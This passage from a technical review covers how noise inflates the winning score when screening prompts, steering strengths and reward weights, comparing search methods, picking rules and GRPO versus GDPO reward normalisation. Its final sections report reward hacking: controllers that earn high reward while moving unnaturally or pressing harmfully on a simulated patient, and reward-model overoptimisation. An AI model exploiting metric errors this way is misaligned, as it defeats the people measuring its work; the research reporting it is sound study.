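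The predictions were less accurate for individual cases than for the averages. With 16 questions, the overstatement was 1.9 points for the smaller model on TREC, compared with a predicted 5.9, and 12.9 points on Banking77, compared with a predicted 7.0. Each figure comes from only four to six rewrites. Hu and Tang also designed this comparison after the runs, so it supports the formulas as a rough guide but not as a precise correction.

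In later rounds, the formula overestimated the inflation. With 16 questions, the gains of rewrites accepted over an earlier winner were 5.2 points too high, while the formula predicted 9.7. The formula assumes fresh questions in every round, but these loops reused theirs, so each new rewrite had to beat an earlier winner's lucky score. The smaller errors still accumulated. With 16 questions, inflation relative to the starting instruction averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 in the second half of the run.

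Using fresh questions in every round may not solve the problem. In the one case where Hu and Tang tried it, the loops accepted twice as many rewrites but ended with a true gain of 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 for loops that reused their questions. This test was exploratory, with three runs on each side, and the loops with fresh questions also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from.

### Stricter acceptance rules

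If most rewrites do harm, a stricter rule should protect the loop. Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three such rules:

- a McNemar test, which accepts a rewrite only if its lead over the current instruction is significant at the 5% level
- the Bayesian threshold, set with estimates from a pilot
- select-then-confirm, which picks the best rewrite on half of the questions and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half

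None of the other rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 questions, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below it on average, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to +0.1, and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below. On TREC, the McNemar test ended 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 below with the larger one. It accepted only three rewrites in its 32 runs, because differences are rarely significant with 16 questions. With 64 questions, greedy acceptance still had the highest average gain over the four combinations of model and task, at 9.3 points, compared with 7.7 to 8.6 for the other rules.

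The Bayesian rule did help with single decisions. When Hu and Tang drew 16 fresh questions for each decision, greedy acceptance lowered true accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision. The Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted a rewrite in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. In a whole run on reused questions, a rewrite already has to beat the current instruction's inflated score, which may be why the Bayesian rule's extra threshold added nothing. A strict rule can also reject the early rewrites that bring the largest real gains.

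### Two prompt optimisers

Hu and Tang found the same inflation in two published tools that improve instructions automatically. One of them, GEPA, uses a language model to study failures and write new instructions, then returns the instructions that score best on the selection set. After 1,000 scored answers with a selection set of 16 questions, the reported gain was 38.8 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77, while the true gains were 19.2 and 1.2. With 256 questions, reported and true gains differed by at most 3 points.

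The larger selection set did not make GEPA's instructions detectably better. After 2,250 scored answers, the true gain on TREC was 18.5 points with a selection set of 16 questions and 19.0 points with a set of 256. With the smaller set, GEPA could try more instructions because it tested each one on fewer questions. Its pool held 91 instructions with the smaller set and 9 with the larger one.

MIPROv2 proposes a list of instructions and then searches within it, so it works more like an ordinary screen. Here the larger set did help on TREC, raising the true gain from 5.8 to 11.4 points, but it required 16 times as many answers. On Banking77 with 16 questions, MIPROv2 reported a gain of 5 points, but the instructions it returned were 1.6 points worse than the original. In three of the ten runs with 16 questions, six to nine instructions tied for the top score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which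 was the original.

### A check on 64 unused questions

Hu and Tang also tested the original and final instructions on 64 questions not used for selection. This check requires 128 extra answers, a tenth of what a loop with 16 selection questions uses. Over 151 such runs, the loops' own reports were 10.8 points too high on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points. The check removed the bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points.

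Shrinking each reported gain with the formula needs no extra answers and also removed most of the average bias, but it left a typical error of 10.7 points. The true gain averaged only 6.2 points in these runs, so even with the check, you can't tell whether a particular loop made progress. Although the 64-question check is unbiased, it was less accurate than the loop's own report for loops with 256 selection questions. Its typical error was 6.7 points, compared with 4.7 for the report, which was only slightly biased and used four times as many questions.

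### What carries over to reward weights and steering strengths

In a steering screen, the winner's score is also inflated because the developer picks the highest of many noisy scores. But a steering screen usually scores a fixed list of settings in an arbitrary order. Overtuning depends on that order, so a more useful measure is regret, which is how much worse the winner is than the best setting on the list. In the running example with 50 questions and a true spread of 5 points, regret is 3 to 5 points on average, much less than the inflation of the winner's score.

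Inflation depends as much on how similar the settings are as on how many there are. For the elastic net with 500 examples, a single split and accuracy as the metric, Schneider and colleagues estimate an inflation of 3.0 points, although each search compared 500 settings on only 100 selection examples. The formula would give about 12 points if the settings were equally good, their errors were independent and accuracy was near 80%. Retraining the winner on all 500 examples before the final test explains part of the difference. Most of the rest is probably due to elastic-net settings making nearly the same mistakes. Shared errors cancel when settings are compared, as *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) also points out. Neither large study tested whether neighbouring steering strengths also make nearly the same mistakes.

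Hu and Tang scored short answers against a key and always used the model's most likely token. A steering screen that uses sampled text and a language-model judge adds noise that differs between settings, which further inflates the winning score. But strengths, unlike instructions, have a natural order, so a developer can compare a winning strength with its neighbours and distrust an isolated peak.

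Screens of reward weights involve fewer settings, but seed noise affects every score. Suppose a developer trains one model with each of four sets of weights, and the true scores and the seed noise both have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. With unlimited test questions, the winner leads the average by about 1 point, and half of that lead is real. If the test has only 500 questions, accuracy is near 70% and the models share half of the question noise, the expected lead is 1.8 points, of which only 0.3 are real. The inflation of 1.5 points is far smaller than the 13 to 20 points in Hu and Tang's loops, but it accounts for most of the apparent improvement.

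The advice to use repeated cross-validation is also hard to follow for reward weights, because five repeats of five splits would mean 25 training runs for each set of weights. Training with several seeds is the closer equivalent. Schneider and colleagues cite a reinforcement learning study by Eimer and colleagues (2023), in which hyperparameters tuned on very few seeds often did badly on new seeds.

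## Search methods and rules for picking a winner

Screening settings requires deciding which ones to measure and which measured one to keep. These decisions are separate, since most search methods work with any picking rule, but developers often treat them as one because the simplest screen measures everything on a list and keeps the top scorer. A poor search can miss a good setting by never measuring it or by dropping it after too few questions. Even if the search measures a good setting, a poor picking rule can lead developers to choose a worse one.

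### Grid search and random search

In grid search, the developer lists a few values for each quantity, measures every combination and keeps all the scores. The running example is a grid of 22 layers and five strengths. Early results don't change what the developer measures next, so the developer uses as many questions on hopeless settings as on promising ones. The search also misses any value between the ones listed, such as a best strength of 7 when the grid contains only 5 and 10.

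In random search, the developer chooses a range for each quantity and the number of settings to try, and a program draws the settings at random. Suppose a developer has 25 training runs to choose two reward weights. A five-by-five grid tries five values of each weight, while random search tries 25 values of each. If one weight hardly matters, the grid has in effect tested only five different settings. The survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) also covers quasi-random search, which spreads the settings more evenly than random draws do.

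Noise weakens the case for random search. On the grid, each value of the important weight appears in five runs, so the developer can average their scores and cut the noise by more than half. Random search tries 25 different values once each, which gives finer coverage, but a developer who just keeps the top score is relying on a single run. To get the benefit of averaging, they have to fit a curve through all 25 results.

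Sixty random settings have a 95% chance of including at least one from the best 5% of the range, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. The search will therefore probably measure a good setting, but the developer may not pick it.

### Successive halving

Successive halving measures many settings briefly, drops the worse half, and measures the rest more thoroughly. The method comes from best-arm identification, the statistical problem of finding the best of several options from noisy samples. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2016) applied it to hyperparameters.

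The table shows a budget for 64 steering settings. Each round uses new questions and adds the results to those from earlier rounds. The standard errors, in percentage points, assume an accuracy of 70%.

| Round | Settings | New questions each | Total questions each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 24 | 9 |
| 3 | 16 | 32 | 56 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 64 | 120 | 4 |
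| 5 | 4 | 128 | 248 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 256 | 504 | 2 |

Every round takes 512 answers, which makes 3,072 in total. If the developer divided the same budget equally, each setting would get 48 questions.

Suppose one setting has a true accuracy of 80%, the other 63 have 70%, and their errors are independent. With 48 questions each, the best setting wins in about one screen in four, because one of the others usually beats it by chance. With successive halving, it wins a little more than half the time. Most failures happen in the first round, which drops the best setting in about a quarter of all searches after eight questions per setting. A developer can reduce this risk by starting with fewer settings or keeping more than half of them after the first round.

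When developers tune reward weights, they usually limit training steps rather than questions, so they can drop the better weights too early even if every score is exact. Suppose one set of weights reaches 50% accuracy after 100 steps and 62% after 800, while another reaches 45% and then 70%. Successive halving drops the second set at step 100. Reward weights may well behave like this. Li and colleagues found that a strong length reward makes a model concise before it becomes accurate, so an early accuracy score could underrate those weights.

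Racing methods test settings on the same problems and drop each one once it looks worse than the leader, rather than in fixed rounds. In *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration*, Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017) describe a rare case in which the tuned program performed worse even on the problems used for tuning. They explain that a racing method can change its leader before trying every problem, and the problems it has tried may be unrepresentative.

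### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation starts with a range for each reward weight or steering strength and a few measured settings. It fits a statistical model that gives every untested setting a predicted score and an uncertainty. It then measures a setting where the prediction is high or the uncertainty is large, refits the model, and repeats. At the end, the developer has the measured scores and the fitted model.

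A lucky score raises the predicted scores for similar settings, so the search moves towards them. Similar settings often produce the same mistakes, so they may share some of the luck. In that case, the new scores seem to confirm the first one but add little evidence.

Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025) measured this effect in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* by comparing Bayesian optimisation with random search on 64 tabular datasets. Each search chose a learning algorithm, its preprocessing steps and their hyperparameters. They repeated each 250-setting search 100 times per dataset and averaged the inflation of every setting proposed at a given step, whether or not it became the leader. In random search, this average should stay near zero because a new proposal doesn't depend on earlier scores. If the average rises during a search, the method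 is adapting to the quirks of the selection set.

With Bayesian optimisation, the average rose significantly on 25 of 29 datasets with two classes, 16 of 19 with more than two, and 3 of 16 regression datasets. On a census dataset used to predict income, the last proposals scored about 0.8 points too high on average, and the selected setting scored 2.2 points too high. With ten-fold cross-validation, these figures were 0.5 and 1.3 points. Across the 29 two-class datasets, the selected settings scored too high by a mean of 3.3 points and a median of 2.3.

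More selection data reduced inflation in random search faster than in Bayesian optimisation. On the census data, with 100 selection examples, the winners from Bayesian optimisation were 1.1 times as inflated as those from random search. With 5,000 examples, they were 3.3 times as inflated. The larger ratio makes the problem look worse than it is, because random search had little inflation left with 5,000 examples.

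Bayesian optimisation found better models than random search, even though it inflated their scores more. Developers can therefore use it to find a good setting, but should trust its reported score even less than one from random search.

### New questions for each setting

Screens usually score every setting on the same questions, which makes comparisons less noisy. Nagler, Schneider and colleagues instead tried making a new random split of the data into training and selection examples for each setting, and the final choice was often better (*Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, 2024).

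The reason is that settings can share errors when they are tested on the same questions. Suppose ten settings have a true accuracy of 70%, ten others have 66%, and each score has a standard error of 5 points. Suppose also that the settings within each group are so similar that a fixed set of questions raises or lowers all their scores together, independently of the other group. The top score then comes from the better group 71% of the time. If each setting instead gets its own questions from a large pool, all twenty errors are independent. Each group now has ten separate chances of a high score, but the better group starts 4 points ahead, so the top score comes from it about 84% of the time.

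The result reverses if testing all twenty settings on the same questions raises or lowers every score by the same amount. A setting from the better group then always wins, compared with 84% of the time when each setting gets its own questions.

Nagler and colleagues derive the same trade-off mathematically. They treat each measured score as the true score plus an error that is correlated between nearby settings. If the selection set is a fifth of the data, two random draws overlap by about a fifth, so redrawing the set for each setting cuts the covariance between two settings' errors to a fifth of what it would be with a shared set. Their bound on the expected loss has one term for picking a bad setting by luck and another for picking a good one by luck, and redrawing makes both more likely. In simulations with one tuned quantity, redrawing helped when many settings near the best one were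 almost as good and the errors weren't strongly correlated. It did harm when the errors were strongly correlated, or even moderately correlated if the true score fell off more sharply around the best setting.

In searches over 500 random settings on tabular data, redrawing a single train-validation split for each setting gave final models about as good as those from five-fold cross-validation, which requires five times as many model fits per setting. Redrawing the folds made little difference to cross-validation, which already scores every setting on all the data. Redrawing also narrowed the gap between random search and Bayesian optimisation. These results are for ROC AUC. With log loss, redrawing rarely helped, and on small datasets it usually made the choice of setting worse.

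Schneider and colleagues reanalysed the same searches for overtuning. With a single split and ROC AUC, redrawing the split for each setting cut the odds of overtuning by 23% and brought the winner's true score 0.6 points closer to that of the best setting tried. It also inflated the winner's measured score by a further 5.5 points. When each setting's score has its own random error, the highest score can overstate performance by more, even as the choice of setting improves. Across all metrics and ways of splitting, redrawing slightly increased the odds of overtuning.

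In a steering screen, a developer could draw a separate set of 50 questions for each setting from a pool of several hundred. This requires no more answers than using the same 50 for every setting. It makes most sense for a large screen in which many neighbouring strengths perform about equally well. With only a few settings, separate sets offer little benefit. Shared questions are better for a final comparison between the two leading settings, because part of the error cancels.

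### Six picking rules on one table

The made-up table below shows eight steering strengths at one layer, each scored on the same 50 questions. Coherence runs from 0 to 100. Two of the rules use the last two columns.

| Strength | Accuracy (%) | Coherence | Average with both neighbours (%) | Posterior mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 95 | – | 65.1 |
| 2 | 66 | 93 | 65.3 | 66.8 |
| 3 | 74 | 90 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
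| 4 | 70 | 86 | 73.3 | 69.3 |
| 5 | 76 | 81 | 70.0 | 69.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 76 | 72.7 | 68.7 |
| 7 | 78 | 68 | 66.7 | 69.0 |
| 8 | 58 | 55 | – | 66.8 |

Choosing the setting with the highest score selects strength 7. It beats strength 5 by one question, and both neighbours of strength 7 score at least 14 points lower than it does.

The developer re-measures the top three strengths by testing each on 200 new questions. Suppose strength 3 now scores 72%, strength 5 scores 70% and strength 7 scores 66%. Combined with the first 50 questions, the accuracies are 72.4%, 71.2% and 68.4%, so the developer picks strength 3. Its lead over strength 5 is still well within the noise. Strength 4 never gets a second test because it wasn't in the top three.

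The posterior mean is a model's best estimate of each true score given all the data. The model here assumes that true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points around the table's average, that neighbouring strengths have a correlation of 0.8, and that each score has an independent error of 6.5 points. Strength 5 has the highest posterior mean. The score for strength 7 drops from 78% to 69%, because under these assumptions most of an isolated peak is luck. If true accuracy did jump at strength 7, the assumed correlation would hide it.

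The one-standard-error rule, known from work on decision trees, picks the simplest option whose score is within one standard error of the best. For steering, the simplest option is the weakest strength. The top score of 78% has a standard error of 5.9 points, so any strength that scores at least 72.1% qualifies, and the weakest of these is strength 3. With 500 questions and the same accuracies, the standard error would be 1.9 points and only strength 7 would qualify. The rule therefore leads to weaker steering mainly when the scores are noisy. The rule is harder to apply to reward weights because they have no obvious order from simple to complex, although a developer could choose the qualifying weights closest to a default.

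A developer who prefers a broad plateau can average each score with those of its two neighbours. This selects strength 4, even though strengths 3, 5 and 7 all score higher. If the errors are independent, averaging three scores reduces the standard error from 6.5 to about 3.7 points. But averaging can also rank a weak setting too highly. Strength 6 comes second with an accuracy of only 64%, because it lies between two high scores. Averaging also works badly on an uneven grid such as 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, where the neighbours of strength 5 may behave quite differently from it.

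The last rule maximises one score subject to a floor on another. With a coherence floor of 75, which Subbiah and colleagues also use, only strengths 1 to 6 qualify, and strength 5 has the highest accuracy among them. Noise affects this rule too. If coherence has a standard error of 3 points, strength 6 passes with a score of 76, but its true coherence could easily be below 75. Requiring a measured score of at least 80 would leave a margin of about 1.7 standard errors, and strength 5 would still pass.

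The six rules select four different strengths (3, 4, 5 and 7). Under the model, their expected accuracies are within about 1 point of each other, so the choice of rule matters little for accuracy here. Coherence falls from 90 at strength 3 to 68 at strength 7, which is a much better reason than accuracy to avoid the top-scoring setting. A floor can be combined with any of the other rules by first removing the settings that fail it.

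### Spending extra measurements on the leaders

Re-measuring the top settings helps most when the number of answers is the main limit. In the running example, with 110 settings, independent errors and a true spread of 5 points, the winner's expected lead over the average setting is 7.8 points. If the developer can collect another 1,000 answers, spreading them over all 110 settings adds nine questions per setting and raises the expected lead to 8.2 points. Using them to test the top five settings on 200 new questions each raises it to about 10 points.

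Eggensperger and colleagues found a similar advantage with random seeds when they tuned a program that solves logic problems by randomised search. The tuning and test runs used the same problem and differed only in their seeds. Tuning with one fixed seed quickly produced excellent scores, but the gains disappeared on 1,000 new seeds. Using 10 or 100 seeds for every setting gave better results on new seeds but took longer. The best approach was fast and reliable because it used few seeds at first and more for the leading settings. A developer tuning reward weights can do the same by retraining the model with new seeds for the two or three leading sets of weights.

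### Reserving data for the final choice

A developer can also split the selection questions in advance, search on one part and use the other to choose among the leaders, but this leaves fewer questions for the search. Suppose the developer has only 100 questions and can generate as many answers as needed. Scoring all 110 settings on all 100 questions gives the winner an expected lead of 9.4 points over the average setting. Searching on 50 questions and choosing among the top five using only the other 50 reduces the expected lead to about 8.8 points. Splitting does worse because the second stage ignores the leaders' results on the first 50 questions, and because the first stage may already have eliminated a good setting.

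Lévesque's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Hyperparameter Optimization* (2018), tested this by tuning support vector machines, a type of classifier, on 118 datasets. Schneider and colleagues report that in these tests, reserving a separate selection set made the final models worse on new data. Redrawing the splits improved the models, especially when there was only a single split, and choosing by the posterior mean could improve them further. Hu and Tang's select-then-confirm rule also splits its questions into two sets, and it ended with a slightly lower score than greedy acceptance.

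These results concern data reserved for choosing a setting. The developer still needs a held-out set to estimate the winner's true score.

### When a lower score is better

If all scores are equally noisy, the top scorer is normally the best choice. However, *Preventing “Overfitting” of Cross-Validation data* (Ng, 1997) shows that a candidate with a worse score can be the better choice when there are many candidates and noise has corrupted the selection data.

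A faulty answer key can make a worse setting score higher than a better one. Suppose the key is wrong on 5 of 50 questions. A setting that answers every question correctly scores 45, while one that scores 47 must have given at least two of the key's wrong answers.

Ng's method, LOOCVCV, estimates the true performance of the top-scoring candidate among n, for different values of n. If the estimate gets worse beyond some n, the method picks a candidate further down the ranking instead of the top one. In Ng's experiments, which covered one domain, it consistently beat picking the top scorer. Schneider and colleagues note that it can be too cautious when there is little noise. It also requires independently drawn candidates, so it works with random search but not with Bayesian optimisation.

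Errors in the scoring program can do more damage than random noise. Eggensperger and colleagues tuned Glucose, a program that decides whether logical formulas have a solution, for speed. The search soon found a setting that seemed to beat the state of the art, but it had triggered a bug that made Glucose report some solvable formulas as unsolvable. Re-measuring the setting with the same scoring program would have confirmed the false result, so they recommend checking the tuned program's answers independently during the search.

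## Choosing reward weights

Developers can try only a few sets of reward weights, and the weights are hard to interpret. A weight of 0.5 can have a large effect on training, a small one or none, depending on how much its reward component varies between responses.

### What a weight does in training

GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. If they all have the right format, the format reward raises every total by the same amount. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes that amount, so the format weight has no effect on that prompt.

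The advantage of a response is the number that sets how strongly training favours or discourages it. Under GRPO it is

A = [w₁(r₁ − r̄₁) + … + wₖ(rₖ − r̄ₖ)] / σ

Here r̄ᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of component i within the group, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's weighted totals. Component i's contribution to the advantage has a standard deviation of wᵢσᵢ/σ, so doubling a component's scale has the same effect as doubling its weight.

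Rewards with equal weights rarely have equal influence. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) train models to call software tools, using a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. At equal weights, the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) study Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task whose reward has eight components. Equal weights work badly there because the standard weights differ greatly in scale.

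Rescaling every component to run from 0 to 1 equalises the ranges of the components but not their influence, which depends on how much each one varies. If 95% of responses have the right format and 50% are correct, the standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.5, so correctness has more than twice the influence. On problems the model solves only 2% of the time, correctness has a standard deviation of 0.14, so format has more influence. The balance also shifts during training, because a component loses influence once nearly every response satisfies it.

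### Normalising after the sum or before it

Suppose a model gives four answers to a maths problem. One is correct but too long, and the other three are wrong but short. Correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of w, so the total rewards are 1, w, w and w. For any w below 1, GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong answer −0.5. Changing w therefore has no effect until it passes 1, when all the signs flip. In groups with more varied answers, the advantages change more gradually with w.

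GDPO, the method that Liu, Dong and colleagues propose, normalises each component separately before adding them up:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄ᵢ)/σᵢ

A = w₁A₁ + … + wₖAₖ

It then normalises these sums once more over the whole training batch, so that adding components doesn't make the updates larger. The table shows the correct answer's advantage in the example before this last step.

| Brevity weight | Normalised after the sum (GRPO) | Normalised per component (GDPO) |
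|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 1.1 | −1.5 | −0.15 |

With GDPO, the weight changes how much this prompt counts relative to others in the batch. The paper's example has two responses and two rewards of 0 or 1. GRPO gives the better response the same advantage whether it scores higher on one reward or on both, while GDPO doubles the advantage when it scores higher on both.

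A drawback of normalising each component separately is that rare differences count for more. Suppose 15 of 16 responses have the right format and 8 are correct. With equal weights and GRPO, a correct format and a correct answer add the same amount to the advantage. With GDPO, which divides each component by its own standard deviation, the format adds 1/0.25 = 4 and the answer 1/0.52 ≈ 1.9. GDPO also stretches judge scores that vary only between 0.80 and 0.82 to the same spread as a component that runs from 0 to 1, even if the variation is mostly noise.

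In the tool-calling experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with GRPO and five times with GDPO. Average accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. On maths problems with a length limit, GDPO had higher accuracy than GRPO in 10 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and fewer overlong responses in all 15. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train a model that answers questions with a search engine.

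A developer who switches between GRPO and GDPO needs to choose the weights again, because a weight of wᵢ under GRPO corresponds roughly to wᵢσᵢ under GDPO, and σᵢ differs between prompts and changes during training.

### When changing the weight does little

The GDPO paper also tests whether a lower length weight lets a model write longer answers. With the correctness weight fixed at 1, it compares length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 in a 7-billion-parameter model. Lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. A developer who tried only weights between 0.5 and 1 would have concluded that the length weight hardly matters.

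Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to writing short answers being much easier than solving the problems, so the model learns to do that first at almost any weight. When a smaller model was trained with equal reward weights, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. Once nearly all answers are short, the length reward barely varies within a group, so its weight has little effect.

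Their remedy is to give the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO and equal weights, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the length weight then steadily increased the share of overlong answers. Changing the reward's form weakened adherence to the length limit more than any of the weights had, and a screen of weights alone would not have included this change.

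### How developers choose weights now

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Recent papers on language models describe coarse grids, weights set by judgement, and small sensitivity tables.

Liu and colleagues used a coarse grid search to weight the six components of their emotion-recognition reward, and it gave each of two measures of evidence half the weight of accuracy. Even three values per weight would make 729 combinations, so a practical grid covers very few of them. Such a search can find weights that work, but it doesn't show that the best-scoring setting is better than similar ones, because its higher score is partly luck.

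*MedCaseAgent* sets its weights by judgement. Four components that concern clinical content and evidence get 0.20 each. Two formatting components get 0.10 each, because their scores tend to reach the maximum early and should not outweigh the content. This method avoids the winner's curse, since the weights are not selected by measured score, but it provides no evidence that the weights are good.

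The paper then compares its chosen weights with the alternatives below. The last row leaves out the reward component for search queries that find the published article about the same patient.

| Weights | Patient facts covered | Images placed | Novelty recognised | Report quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 86.30 | 74.12 | 59.08 | 67.23 | 71.68 |
| Equal | 85.08 | 73.95 | 58.21 | 66.47 | 70.93 |
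| More on retrieval and evidence | 84.79 | 72.49 | 60.02 | 66.48 | 70.95 |
| More on quality and images | 83.25 | 74.63 | 57.85 | 66.86 | 70.65 |
| No source-article reward | 84.26 | 73.91 | 55.78 | 65.37 | 69.83 |

The first four averages lie within 1.03 points of each other, and the paper gives no error bars or number of seeds for them. In the seed studies described earlier, the standard deviation between seeds was often around 0.5 points. If the same holds here and each row comes from one run, the highest and lowest of four equally good sets of weights would differ by 2.06 × 0.5 ≈ 1.03 points on average. The table is therefore not enough to rank these four. None of them seems to ruin the model, but they are only four points in a space of five free ratios.

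The evidence for the source-article reward is stronger. Removing it lowers the average by 1.85 points (about 2.6 standard errors under the same assumption) and novelty recognition by 3.3 points.

A developer would need about five seeds for each set of weights to reliably detect a true difference of 1 point. Comparing four sets would then take 20 training runs. If the budget allows only four runs, it may be better to compare very different weights, whose effects are more likely to exceed the noise.

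### A direct test of reward overfitting

A set of weights can also be the best choice for one training configuration and a poor one for another. Booth and colleagues, who tested this, call a reward function overfit if it beats an alternative under the training conditions used to design it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of conditions.

The test task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200 per episode, in which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Each number could take one of nine values, and 5,196 reward functions remained after removing those that clearly reward the wrong behaviour.

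Booth and colleagues trained ten agents on each function with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action. They ranked the functions by average true score, then repeated the experiment with other discount factors, which set how much future rewards count, and other learning rates, which set how large each update is. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, adjusted for ties.

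| Change in training | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 or 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 or 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 or 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 or 0.05 | 0.11 |

Without ties, a correlation of 0.12 means that two functions keep their order 56% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%.

A second experiment used 107 reward functions written by experts and four learning algorithms: Q-learning, DDQN, A2C and PPO. Five of the six pairs of algorithms had rank correlations between −0.08 and 0.13. The sixth pair, PPO and A2C, had a correlation of 0.25, and both did best with the plain reward that gives 1 for each step without hunger.

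The reward functions came from a study in which 30 experts each had an hour to choose one, along with an algorithm and its hyperparameters. The experts tried an average of 4.1 different functions. Booth and colleagues assessed the 22 who had tried several and whose final function encoded the task in at least the easiest layouts. Of these, 15 had overfitted, meaning that one of their earlier functions clearly beat the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms.

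### How far the gridworld results go

Noise explains some of the low correlations. Averages over ten runs still vary by chance, and this variation in either ranking pulls the correlation towards zero. If scores are roughly normal and half of their variance is noise, a true rank correlation of 0.2 appears as 0.1. But noise would have to make up about 84% of the variance to reduce a true correlation of 0.8 to 0.1. Ranking the functions again under the same conditions, with new runs, would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

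Booth and colleagues repeated some extreme cases. With one reward function, agents averaged 232,055 steps without hunger over the course of training with DDQN, but only 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C. The reversal was real, but the gap shrank by almost half, as one would expect after picking the most extreme case from noisy results. A Q-learning case held up in 1,000 new runs, with about 94,000 steps at a discount factor of 0.8 and 13,000 at 0.99. In 16 of 18 further tests, the best function for one configuration significantly beat a function from the top three for another.

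The figure of 15 out of 22 is less certain. An earlier function counted as better if it led by 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, or 4 steps per episode. With about three earlier functions and three algorithms, each expert had around nine chances to cross that threshold, and some may have crossed it by luck. The test also replaced the expert's own algorithm and hyperparameters with standard ones, so a function that worked well only with the expert's choices counted as overfit, even if the expert never meant to use it with anything else.

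These results all come from one simple task. The discount factor also affects the task itself, because at 0.5 a reward seven steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one, and the food and water could be 16 steps apart. Language-model training with GRPO usually gives one undiscounted reward per response, so the result for discount factors may not carry over. The results for algorithms and learning rates are more relevant, and they suggest that a developer who changes either after choosing the weights should test the weights again.

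### Automated reward design

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model designs reward functions by trial and error. The model writes several functions as code, a program trains a controller for a simulated robot on each, and the model revises the best function based on the results. The paper describes 14 published methods in a common framework and compares six of them, most with 40 training runs per search.

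Of 30 design choices tested on nine tasks with five seeds each, only four clearly helped, and most made little difference. One of the four was evaluating the controller from the point in training where it earned the most reward, instead of the final one. Giving the language model separate feedback on each reward component had no clear benefit.

Later rounds of revision also brought diminishing returns. The paper suggests this is because most of the reward functions are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. The rewards did not get closer to the benchmark's own reward over five rounds, and closeness hardly predicted the score. Quite different rewards can evidently train similarly good controllers, so a developer may gain more from adding or changing a reward component than from adjusting the weights further.

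The paper's own screen started from an existing method, tried 24 configurations on four tasks, and stopped when one led the original by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stopping at a high score tends to inflate the estimated lead. But the new method still ranked above the original after the paper excluded all seven tasks used during development, which is good evidence that the screen picked a better method.

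### A noisy screen and a wrong metric

The same paper found controllers that scored well without doing what the designers wanted. On two tasks in which a humanoid robot was meant to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained controllers earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward. Two raters, both co-authors, judged the movement unnatural in all nine. Hand-written controllers that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned similar rewards. A robot that scratched a simulated patient's arm scored well even though it pressed with over 3,000 newtons at one point, enough to cause severe pain.

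These scores were not lucky. The controllers would score well again on new trials, because the metric rewards the wrong behaviour. To separate the two problems, write a setting's measured score as

measured score = true score + metric error + noise

The metric error is how much the metric would overrate or underrate the setting even with unlimited data. A screen favours settings with high values of all three terms, but more questions and seeds reduce only the noise.

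In the earlier example with four sets of reward weights, true scores and seed noise both had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and the winner's score was about 0.5 points too high. With nine seeds per set, the noise falls to 0.23 points and the overstatement to less than 0.1. If the same 0.7 points of error came instead from a judge that scores some writing styles too high, the overstatement would again be about 0.5 points, but adding seeds or questions would not reduce it. More data can make the choice worse if one set of weights trains the model to write in those styles, because without noise that set wins every time.

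Training exploits errors in a metric much more than a screen does, because it can search a vast range of responses instead of a short list of settings. Many rewards come from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to predict which response people would choose. Training finds responses that this model overrates, so the predicted reward keeps rising while true quality levels off and then falls. This is called reward-model overoptimisation.

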